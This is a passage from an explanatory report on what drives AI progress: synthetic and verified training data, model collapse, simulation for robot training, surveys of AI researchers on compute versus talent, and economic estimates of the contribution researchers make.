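The 3 per cent figure is itself doubtful. Sanh and colleagues don't give it. They report about 90 hours on eight chips, or 720 chip-hours, which is 3 per cent of the roughly 24,600 chip-hours they list for RoBERTa. RoBERTa took more compute to train than BERT, the actual teacher, so if the figure comes from that comparison, the saving relative to BERT was smaller.

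A teacher model can also generate new training text for the student. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how synthetic text can save training compute. Synthetic text may help explain why Mertens and colleagues found Microsoft's models 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. If larger models wrote some of the training text, the comparison omits their compute.

Distillation gives a small model abilities that a larger one already has, so it can't replace larger training runs at the frontier. A developer who has the best model needs another source of correct answers.

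### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can turn compute into training data. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each result, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code the model wrote. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. People still have to write the problems and the checking programs, but compute produces the solutions.

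The compute needed to generate a correct solution depends on how often the model succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in ten tries will produce about 100 correct solutions to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. Epoch AI suggests that training small models such as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. A developer therefore needs a reasonably capable model, and the data to train it, before using compute to generate more data.

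Hard problems also require a more accurate checker, because fewer attempts at them are correct. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 2 per cent of incorrect ones. If half of 10,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 5,000 correct solutions and 100 incorrect ones. If only 1 per cent are correct, the same checker accepts 100 correct solutions and 198 incorrect ones, so about two-thirds of the new training data is wrong.

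*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. It finds that retraining on filtered synthetic data can make a model better or worse, depending on how biased and selective the checker is and how much data it filters.

Models often judge their own work poorly. According to the review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, having a model revise its own text usually stops helping after a few rounds, and models often fail to correct an error even when someone points to it. Their reflections can also reinforce a mistaken belief. Using more compute for self-criticism is therefore a weak substitute for an outside check.

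According to Epoch AI, the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models mentioned earlier was measured on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH. Their science and mathematics questions have definite answers, so the figure is weak evidence of similar gains in legal advice or fiction, where no program can reliably mark the result.

### Training on unchecked output

When models are trained on unchecked text from earlier models, quality can fall from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia text. They then used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process.

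When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by its predecessor. The first sample will omit the fact about 37 per cent of the time, and no later model can then recover it. After ten generations the fact will have disappeared in about 84 per cent of cases, even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Real models also make errors, which later models learn. Shumailov and colleagues found that later models wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced.

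When none of the original text was kept, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, worsened "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The size of the change is hard to judge because the paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the first model. When a random 10 per cent of the original text was mixed in at each generation, performance fell only slightly.

This is good evidence that careless reuse does harm, but the experiment is far from normal practice. No laboratory would discard all its human text, and nobody in the experiment filtered the generated text for quality. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) says that later research has proposed keeping some human data as a simple remedy. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that developers can also prevent collapse by using a verifier to select the better examples.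 *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that changing the training loss reduced the damage in tests with newer models, including LLaMA 3.

Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic text models can safely be trained on. The review of self-improvement describes collapse as highly sensitive to even small amounts. That is hard to reconcile with the mild loss that Shumailov and colleagues saw when 90 per cent of the original text was missing. The quality of the generated text probably matters more than its share of the training data.

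### Why simulation works for walking

Robot developers can generate data by letting a virtual robot practise in a physics simulator. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that basically every company making a humanoid robot now teaches it to walk this way. The company Figure built a virtual copy of its robot, which made millions of attempts to walk while a program graded them. Figure then installed the resulting network on the physical robot, and it could walk. Skild, another robotics company, trained a controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years that let a four-legged robot keep moving after engineers sawed its legs in half.

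Walking is easy to grade. A robot that takes two steps before it falls has done better than one that falls at once, so the program can reward progress even in early failures. The physics is also relatively simple, since most of the contact is between feet and the ground. Developers don't know exactly how slippery a real floor will be, so they use domain randomisation, which means varying the terrain across thousands of simulations and training a controller that copes with all of them.

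Manipulation is harder to learn by trial and error. A virtual robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer, so it never earns a reward. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, researchers could not teach the task by rewarding only complete success. When they added rewards for intermediate steps, such as picking up the hammer, training took 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours, which saved most of the compute.

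The robot trained without demonstrations also held the hammer in an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in reality, partly because the simulator did not model friction perfectly. Within the simulator, the grading program would still count that grip as a success. The difference between simulated and real behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap. It tends to be wider for manipulation, which depends on small forces between fingers and objects, and for soft materials such as cloth or food, which can deform in countless ways.

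### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand showed how far compute could narrow the gap. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a controller for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves needed to solve the puzzle, so the hand only had to carry them out. Training took several months on 64 high-end graphics chips and 920 other machines, and gave the controller about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

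Even so, people had to build a good simulator. The virtual cube had 26 separate pieces, which jammed too easily when their edges were perfectly square. The researchers bevelled each edge by 1.4 mm, and the faces then turned well enough. They relied on randomisation instead of trying to match the friction of a real cube exactly.

They also automated the randomisation. Training began with a single simulated environment. A program then set one property, such as friction or the size of the cube, to the edge of its current range and tested the controller. It widened the range if the controller did well and narrowed it if the controller did badly, so conditions became harder only when the controller could handle the existing ones.

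Akkaya and colleagues compared this with ranges set by hand, on the easier task of turning a block to a requested position. The table gives the average number of successful turns in a row, up to 50.

| How the conditions varied | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

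The first two controllers did about equally well in simulation, but one was five times as good on the real hand. This is partly because the simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the controller trained on them. A developer who looked only at the simulator would have chosen the wrong controller, though each real result is an average of only ten trials.

The best controller completed a very hard sequence of 26 face turns on the cube in two trials out of ten, and half of the sequence in six. It used a special cube that reported the position of its own faces. With cameras alone, the system completed half the sequence twice and never finished it. Hardware changes also hurt performance. OpenAI's earlier block-turning controller had averaged 18.8 turns in a row, but managed only 4.0 when the researchers reran it on their updated robot.

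### Computer-made images

The hand's camera system also used generated data for vision. Akkaya and colleagues trained it only on computer-made images of the cube. The program that drew each image had also placed the cube, so it could label the cube's position exactly without anyone measuring it. However, the images might not look enough like real ones.

Randomising the lighting, materials and camera positions solved most of that problem. On real images, the system misjudged the cube's orientation by 7.8 degrees on average. Without randomisation the error was 128.8 degrees, no better than random guessing (about 126 degrees). On simulated images, the version without randomisation was more accurate, with an error of 4.0 degrees against 6.5.

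This comparison measures the gain from randomisation and does not include a system trained on real photographs. The task was also narrow, with one known object in a fixed cage. For ordinary photographs, which contain objects that nobody has modelled, developers more often have an AI model label real images. For SAM 3, described earlier, people first had to check enough labels to train the AI checkers.

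### Simulated data in 2026

A project at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) tests whether much greater variety can close the gap for manipulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a dataset of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, totalling 5,704 hours, in about 94,200 virtual environments. A conventional planning program generated the demonstrations without reinforcement learning. For each task, it chose a grasp, calculated a path and moved the virtual robot. The researchers discarded failed attempts. The planner succeeded in about 80 per cent of attempts to pick up objects with a fixed arm, but in only about 25 per cent of attempts to open drawers and cabinets with a mobile robot.

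The data was cheap. Ai2 puts the cost at $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, so regenerating the whole dataset would cost roughly $11,000 to $29,000, not counting the work of building the simulator. The speed advantage was smaller, with each graphics chip producing data only about 2.6 times as fast as Ai2 estimates a human operator would.

A model trained only on this data succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 pick-and-place trials on a real arm, with objects and rooms it had not seen. π0.5, which trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2 per cent. Ai2 attributes the difference to the data, but the model's design seems to have mattered too. In Ai2's own tests, a second model that trained on the same simulated data but copied the design of π0.5's predecessor reached only 46.5 per cent.

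More demonstrations improved object picking, both in simulation and in reality. Adding more environments without more demonstrations made little difference, although Lin and colleagues had found variety more useful than quantity in real recordings. Picking may be too easy a task to show the benefit of variety, and each virtual environment already contained several rooms.

Opening doors went much worse. A specialised model opened 77.7 per cent of simulated doors, but a real robot opened a door in only two of nine trials. Hardware faults contributed to the failures. Ai2 limited the project to rigid objects and objects with simple joints, such as doors and drawers, because simulators are accurate enough for these. It left out cloth, food and inserting a peg into a hole.

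*MolmoSpaces* (2026), which presents the virtual environments behind the project, reports that simulated and real results correlate strongly, but calls simulation "inherently imperfect". Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the robot project, told Understanding AI that enough diversity can overcome the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic about simulation.

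### Learned simulators

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene will change after an action. It could eventually replace hand-written physics for things like cloth, which are easier to film than to describe in equations. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026) is a large test of the idea. Its models have between 22 million and 8 billion parameters and trained on 6,692 hours of robot actions, over 90 per cent of them from real robots.

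In RoboJEPA, a separate vision network turns each camera image into a set of numbers that summarise its content, and the world model predicts how those numbers will change rather than predicting every pixel. To perform a task, the robot receives a picture of the finished result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements and chooses the one whose outcome is closest to the picture. This planning uses compute at run time in place of demonstrations of that particular task.

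Training compute determined which tasks models could do. In simulated kitchens, models needed about 10^20 FLOP of training to move a robot arm to a target, and about 3 × 10^20 to do so while holding an object. Going around an obstacle took between 10^21 and 10^22, and no model trained with less than about 10^22 could push an object towards a target.

On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67 per cent of trials, lifted it in 50 per cent and completed pick-and-place in 27 per cent. π0.5 completed pick-and-place in 53 per cent of trials but never succeeded at the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because π0.5 had different training and received written instructions instead of a picture.

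Prediction error followed a scaling law in which the exponent itself changes with compute:

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

L is the prediction error on scenes the model has not seen, C is training compute in FLOP, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. A, α and γ are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the larger models more accurately than an ordinary power law.

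For real-robot recordings, the fitted constants imply that the error falls from about 0.29 at 10^20 FLOP to 0.26 at 10^21, 0.23 at 10^22 and 0.22 at 10^23. The largest models are already close to the limit, E, which is 0.218, so much more compute would hardly help. Zholus and colleagues describe their models as near saturation under their current training and data budget.

A different training method lowered that limit. With it, models learned to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, and the training included sharper images, so each training step took more compute. Above about 10^21 FLOP in total, however, the new method gave a lower error for the same compute, without any new recordings.

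## What do AI researchers say limits their work?

In the summer of 2022, CSET, a research group at Georgetown, surveyed AI researchers, and most said their projects needed people more than compute. But when asked about the past decade's progress, more of them strongly credited compute than any other factor. These answers can both be right, because few researchers work on the record-setting models that use the most compute.

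### How CSET ran its survey

According to *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET found its respondents by collecting 27,172 email addresses of researchers at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Academics dominated this list, so CSET used LinkedIn to add 3,894 people from industry, such as machine-learning engineers and technical staff at AI start-ups.

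CSET received and analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. Respondents could name more than one field, and 151 worked in computer vision, 143 in language, 80 in reinforcement learning, 72 in robotics and 160 in other fields.

### What the respondents said

The survey asked each researcher about the project of the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. Ninety per cent rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to that project's success. Only 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 per cent of unique data.

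The question's wording favoured talent over compute and data. Almost every research project needs specialised knowledge, but many need only data that anyone can download and a modest amount of compute. A researcher who needed four graphics chips for a project could still truthfully say that large amounts of compute were unimportant to it.

Respondents also favoured talent when asked what they would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. These answers partly reflect the resources respondents already had. Most academics in the survey used on-site hardware that their institution had often already paid for, so they had less reason to spend the extra money on chips.

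CSET also asked how often shortages had changed respondents' plans over the previous two years. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. They had also revised projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but not significantly more or less often for lack of researchers. Still, 76 per cent had at least "sometimes" revised a project because of a compute shortage, while 43 per cent had never rejected a project for that reason. A lack of compute seems to lead researchers to scale down projects more often than abandon them.

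Respondents gave quite different answers about the field as a whole. The table shows the share of respondents who strongly agreed that each factor had driven AI progress over the past decade, or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
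| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. Having more researchers came last among the factors for the next decade, although most respondents would have spent extra money on staff. They may have wanted a skilled colleague on their own team without thinking the whole field needed more people. Some may also have counted talented researchers' work as part of better algorithms.

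### Do the fields differ?

Gelles and colleagues report their main results for all fields combined and put comparisons between subfields in an online appendix. The main results therefore can't show whether roboticists lack data more than language researchers do, or whether vision researchers have enough compute.

Even separate figures for each field would be imprecise. A result near 50 per cent would have a margin of error from chance alone of about 12 percentage points for the 72 roboticists and 8 points for the 151 vision researchers. Academics were also more likely to work in robotics and reinforcement learning, and industry researchers were more likely to work on language, so an apparent difference between fields could be a difference between universities and companies.

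Gelles and colleagues name language modellers, heavy users of compute and employees of start-ups among the groups with distinctive needs or preferences, but consider these groups too small to support strong conclusions.

### Why the answers don't contradict each other

Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's full report, argues in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (2023) that most researchers work far from the frontier. The familiar charts of rising training compute mostly come from one database of notable models. About 75 per cent of the latest 25 models in it with known compute were language models, but at most about a third of CSET's respondents worked on language.

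The survey's answer scale shows how large the gap was. CSET measured compute in GPU-hours, the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI researchers use) multiplied by the hours they ran. The highest answer was "more than 500,000", and so few people chose it that CSET merged it with the one below. A leading GPU of 2022 performed roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour of training. Training Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which at that rate would have needed about 5 million GPU-hours, ten times the threshold for the highest answer.

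Researchers also choose projects that suit the resources they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. Gelles and Kinoshita explain in the same way why academics worried less about compute than policymakers expected (*Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?*, AIhub, 2024).

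Researchers who used the most compute worried most about not having enough of it, and academics in this group were the most concerned. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed their plans because of a shortage. At a CSET event in May 2023, Musser offered two possible explanations for why projects differ so much in compute. One is that everyone would like to do compute-intensive work but most people lack access. The other is that extra compute helps much more in some kinds of research than in others, and researchers choose their work accordingly.

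Musser thinks the worries of heavy users of compute support the second explanation, because if the first were correct, the people with the least compute would probably complain most. But both explanations can be true, since people who lack access to compute may move into research that needs less of it. Gelles and Kinoshita accept that more compute might let academics solve problems they can't tackle now.

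### Academic and industrial researchers

CSET found a much smaller gap in compute between universities and companies than the public debate suggests. Academics reported spending significantly less than industry researchers on compute for their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours. Academics were also not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade.

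GPU-hours don't account for chip speed, so an academic with old, slow chips can report as many as an engineer with the newest ones. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer GPU-hours to spending as a measure, because many academics use university hardware or get discounts from cloud companies. Eighteen per cent of industry researchers and 9 per cent of academics reported neither measure. If the heaviest industrial users were among them, the comparison would understate industry's compute.

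Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But according to *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the full CSET report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 70 per cent of academics named better pay as an important reason to move to industry, while 35 per cent named better computing resources.

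Later research also finds that typical projects in both academia and industry use few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four, and academic and industrial papers did not differ significantly. Only papers on pre-training, 13 per cent of the total, used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Most of the other papers adapted or studied models that someone else had already trained.

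These figures probably understate the compute behind the papers. Only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. For the 140 papers where they could compare the published GPU count with the author's answer, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they published and 15 per cent had used fewer. Some of the unreported GPUs had run experiments that were left out of the paper. When Hao and colleagues measured processing power instead of counting GPUs, industry dominated the top of the range.

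At the frontier, the compute gap between industry and academia is very large. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. A few companies can have far more compute than any university even when the typical company researcher has about as much as the typical academic.

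### How far can the CSET survey be trusted?

CSET's 533 responses came from a list of 31,066 addresses, a response rate of 1.7 per cent. Musser said at the event that many of the addresses were probably no longer in use, so the rate among people who saw the invitation must have been higher. He also argued that the number of responses matters much more than the rate. That is true of random error, which is only about 4 percentage points for 533 responses, but a large sample doesn't remove the bias that arises if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

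The direction of such a bias is hard to guess. Researchers frustrated by a lack of compute may have been especially keen to answer a survey about it, in which case the true level of concern would be even lower than the survey found. Staff at frontier laboratories may have been too busy to answer or unwilling to discuss their work, in which case the survey would have missed some of the heaviest users of compute.

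CSET's checks do little to show whether the respondents were representative of everyone invited. Musser described the academic respondents as evenly spread over higher- and lower-ranked universities, but the paper counts the email domains of everyone invited, including people who never replied. CSET also collected 47 extra responses through personal networks and found that they did not change its core results. Those people had also chosen to take part, so their answers reveal little about the majority who did not reply.

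Respondents' preferences and self-interest may also have influenced their answers. CSET warns that researchers may predict a larger role for algorithms because they find new ideas more interesting than brute force (quoted by Gilbert + Tobin). Researchers may also find it flattering to say that talent matters most. On the other hand, they may emphasise compute because they want someone else to pay for it. When CSET asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff.

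The sample covers only the United States. It leaves out researchers in China, whose access to advanced chips the US government began restricting in October 2022, and researchers in countries with much less hardware.

The survey also took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2 per cent of accepted papers in 2022 and 35 per cent in 2024. Many researchers therefore now work on topics that were rare in CSET's sample. They may not all need far more compute, since half of the papers that reported a GPU count used four or fewer.

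The forecast that compute would matter less has had a mixed record so far. Many people doubted that the growth of compute could last. An earlier CSET report, which Musser co-wrote, calculated that if the trend of the 2010s continued, training one model could cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. Growth has slowed from the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI measured in 2018, but according to Epoch AI, compute for frontier language models still grows fivefold a year.

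### Half as many researchers, or half as much data

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on another survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 people who answered had published at leading AI venues. The survey included a question on how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on larger and more available datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

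Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least with half the researcher effort or half the algorithmic progress. CSET's respondents also ranked compute first for the past decade, and researchers and algorithms last. But Grace and colleagues stress that their respondents' answers were fairly even across the five inputs, which they take as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

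The comparison is uneven because "half" means different things for different inputs. Suppose the price of computing fell 20-fold over the decade. If it had fallen half as much on a logarithmic scale, computing would have ended up about 4.5 times as expensive as it did, and the same budget would have bought less than a quarter of the compute. If it had fallen half as much in dollars, computing would have ended up over ten times as expensive as it did. Halving researcher effort removes only half of it. Compute may therefore have come first partly because respondents had to imagine losing a larger share of it.

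Many respondents may also have misread the question. Grace and colleagues received far more answers of 0 per cent (no effect) and 100 per cent (no progress at all) than they expected. It seems unlikely that many AI researchers think half the funding would have meant no progress.

An older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), asked experts how unlimited compute would affect the pace of AI research. Of those surveyed, 51.2 per cent expected the pace to at least double, and the rest expected a smaller effect. As Gelles and colleagues point out, the survey didn't ask the same question about data or talent, so we can't use its results to rank the three inputs.

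### Surveys since ChatGPT

More recent surveys and interviews are about the future of AI and do not repeat CSET's questions about budgets and abandoned projects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about the prospect of AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Sixteen of the interviews covered what might limit this, and compute came up as a limit in 11 of them and data in 5.

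The question was different from CSET's, so the answers don't necessarily contradict its result. If AI systems did the research, a shortage of human researchers would matter much less, and compute would be an obvious remaining limit. But many participants thought AI systems still lacked creativity, and two thought the harder problem was telling good ideas from bad ones. Some also saw limited compute as an engineering problem that more investment could solve.

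A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and its presidential panel on the future of AI research had 475 respondents. Of these, 76 per cent doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The result concerns only whether scaling is enough to reach that distant goal, though people sometimes cite it as evidence against the importance of compute. A respondent could believe that compute produced most of the past decade's progress, want more of it for the next project, and still think that general intelligence will require a new idea. "Scaling up" can also include more data, so the result doesn't separate views on compute from views on data.

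## How much do the number and quality of researchers matter?

Researchers clearly matter to AI progress, but nobody has reliably measured how much. One study estimates that their role is large, but it relies on payroll figures for the whole US research industry. Comparisons between fields show no simple link between the number of papers and the pace of progress. Exceptional people have sped up some advances, but other groups were often close behind.

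### Why talent is hard to measure

Talent has no unit of measurement like the FLOP for compute or the token for text. Studies of finished models attribute its effects to algorithms and data, and they miss some contributions altogether, such as a researcher's decision to cancel an experiment that would have wasted a month of computing time.

Researchers are also hard to count. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025, notes that US universities awarded only 205 doctorates in "artificial intelligence" in 2022. They awarded another 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could do similar work. Degree counts also leave out some talented people, such as the researchers OpenAI has hired straight from high school.

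From 2015 to 2022, US job postings that asked for AI software skills grew by 31.7 per cent a year, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9 per cent. The Council infers that demand for talent was outgrowing supply, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. Many of these jobs probably involved using AI rather than improving it, so the gap is weak evidence of a shortage at the frontier.

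Counts of papers have a similar weakness. The paper that introduced the transformer counts once, like a paper that nobody ever used.

### A formula for the contribution of researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to estimate the role of researchers from several decades of records. They found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing resources doubled about every two. To explain the difference, they used a production function:

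Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is research output, K is the stock of computing power and L is the number of researchers. A stands for everything else that affects productivity.

Suppose the number of researchers stays the same while computing power doubles five times in ten years, a 32-fold increase. Since 32^0.2 = 2, research output doubles, as papers and patents did. Without any extra computing power, doubling output would take 2.4 times as many researchers.

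Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computing was the main driver of progress and that people underrate the role of researchers. The two claims are compatible. In the formula, 1 per cent more researchers adds about 0.8 per cent to output, while 1 per cent more computing power adds 0.2 per cent. But computing power grew so much faster than the workforce that it still contributed more.

Douglas and Verstyuk based their exponents on shares of income rather than fitting them to the historical record. In standard economic theory, an input's exponent equals its share of income in a competitive market. In 2017, employees' pay made up about 80 per cent of value added (sales minus purchases from other firms) in the US industry for scientific research and development services, so they used 0.8 for researchers and the remaining 0.2 for computing.

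They kept those exponents fixed and adjusted only the height of each curve. The formula then accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in papers, 93 per cent in patents and 73 per cent in an index of benchmark results. These figures are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because all these series rose for most of the period, and many other rising series would also fit fairly well.

### Does the formula suit AI?

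A labour share of 80 per cent looks too high for the companies that train the largest models. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, these companies spend 29 to 49 per cent of their total costs on labour. The table shows the formula's results for those shares, assuming that all the rest goes to computing. The last column also assumes that computing power doubles every two years and the workforce stays the same.

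| Labour's share | Gain from doubling computing | Gain from doubling researchers | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (research industry) | 15% | 74% | 10 years |
| 49% (frontier laboratories, high) | 42% | 40% | 3.9 years |
| 29% (frontier laboratories, low) | 64% | 22% | 2.8 years |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because one is a share of value added and the others are shares of cost. Value added excludes purchases from other companies, so a laboratory that rents its chips could have a high payroll share even if it spends heavily on computing. But Douglas and Verstyuk note that computing's true exponent could be even lower, because their remaining 20 per cent also has to cover inputs such as energy.

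Benchmark results fit more than one explanation. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from thousands of tests and found that the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, which fits the bottom row of the table. But they suggest the cause could instead be growth in AI's share of all computing power, which their formula assumes stayed constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022.

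If computing power for AI research had doubled every six months, as the training compute of notable models did over roughly that period, even an exponent of 0.2 on computing power would make output double every 2.5 years. The record is therefore consistent with either a small role for researchers and slow growth in computing power, or a large role and fast growth. The index also rises when researchers report results on new tests, so part of its growth comes from more testing rather than better models.

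The workforce figures are also a poor match for the output. Douglas and Verstyuk count computer scientists and systems analysts in the United States, most of whom don't work on AI, but they count papers and patents from around the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, finds that China received 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024.

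The same report shows that the ten-year doubling time no longer holds for patents. The number of AI patents granted each year rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, doubling about every 2.8 years. Publications grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every eight years. The growth in patents does not necessarily mean that AI research sped up, because it could also have happened if Chinese organisations began applying for patents more readily.

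The formula is least informative about researcher quality. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that average skill stayed constant, partly because these occupations have paid a steady premium over other jobs since 1970. That average covers a very large workforce, so a few hundred exceptional researchers would hardly change it.

### Do fields with more researchers progress faster?

Computer vision would have pulled far ahead of language if the number of researchers determined the pace of progress. In *The state of global AI research*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, counted about 1.2 million AI papers from 2017 to 2022. Almost three times as many were about vision as about language, and robotics also had more papers than language.

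The table adds two newer measures. The shares for 2019 to 2024 are estimates, calculated from the Emerging Technology Observatory's counts of papers with Chinese authors and China's rounded share of each field. The attendance figures come from Stanford HAI and combine two large conferences per field.

| Field | Papers, 2017–2022 | Growth, 2017–2022 | Share of AI papers, 2017–2022 | Share, 2019–2024 | Conference attendance, 2025 |
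|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 400,000 | 121% | 32% | about 31% | 17,100 |
| Language | 135,000 | 104% | 11% | about 10% | 12,600 |
| Robotics | 185,000 | 54% | 15% | about 13% | 15,000 |

The number of researchers may affect how fast a field progresses, but it doesn't determine which field progresses fastest. Vision and language papers grew at similar rates, and their shares of AI research hardly changed, yet language models went from writing a few coherent paragraphs to working as coding assistants. Robotics had more papers than language, but robots still struggle with housework.

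It is also unclear whether more researchers lead to faster progress, since researchers tend to join fields where progress looks likely. Zachary Arnold, who led the analysis at CSET, said that many open problems in robotics "have proven really hard to fix", according to the technology news site OODA Loop. Slow progress may therefore have limited the growth of robotics research, rather than the other way round.

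More recent growth depends heavily on the country and on how one defines the field. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the number of language papers with US authors grew by only 17 per cent from 2019 to 2024, while the number of those on large language models grew by 288 per cent. Many researchers probably moved to large language models from other language topics. In China, the Observatory's count of robotics papers rose by 86 per cent and its count of language papers by 71 per cent.

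Even the size of a field is hard to establish. Stanford HAI counts about 5,000 robotics papers in 2024, compared with 118,000 on vision and 53,000 on language, but it includes only AI papers within computer science. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Surviving the Paper Deluge* (2026) reports that one robotics conference, ICRA, published about 1,800 papers that year. It also cites an estimate of 70,000 papers containing the word "robotics" in 2025.

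Fields also overlap. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* describes a group of papers on visual navigation, of which 53 per cent relate to robotics, 52 per cent to vision and 23 per cent to language. An analyst could reasonably assign the group to either robotics or vision.

### The research that nobody publishes

Paper counts leave out much of the work behind the most capable models. The Emerging Technology Observatory covers only research that is public and has an English title or abstract. If a company keeps a new training method secret, that work isn't counted, even if the method produces the best model of the year.

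Publication counts probably miss much of industry's research. Stanford HAI finds that industry wrote 11.5 per cent of the AI papers with known affiliations in 2024, but developed 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Academia wrote 68 per cent of the papers and developed one of the models. Companies also appear to publish less of their best work than they used to. They contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 and 6 in 2024.

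Counting researchers from published papers is least reliable for comparisons that include language, because companies now do nearly all the work on frontier language models. Far more people could be behind that progress than the papers suggest. A proper test of the link between headcount and the pace of progress would need staff numbers by field from the main laboratories, ideally with some measure of experience.

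### Small teams behind large advances

Small teams have made some of the most important advances. Three people built AlexNet, and eight wrote *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer. The transformer later became the most valuable algorithmic change in language modelling, yet the final training run for the larger of the paper's two main models took only three and a half days on eight graphics chips.

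But the transformer's eight inventors share the credit for its value with others. Other researchers had already developed attention, and Google provided colleagues, software and chips for trial runs. Much of the transformer's value also came later, when other teams trained far larger versions.

Famous examples also leave out the many small teams that produced nothing anyone remembers.

### Would someone else have found it?

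Several major ideas came from two groups at nearly the same time.

| Idea | One group | Another group | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating without reading one word at a time | Facebook, May 2017 | Google's transformer, June 2017 | 5 weeks |
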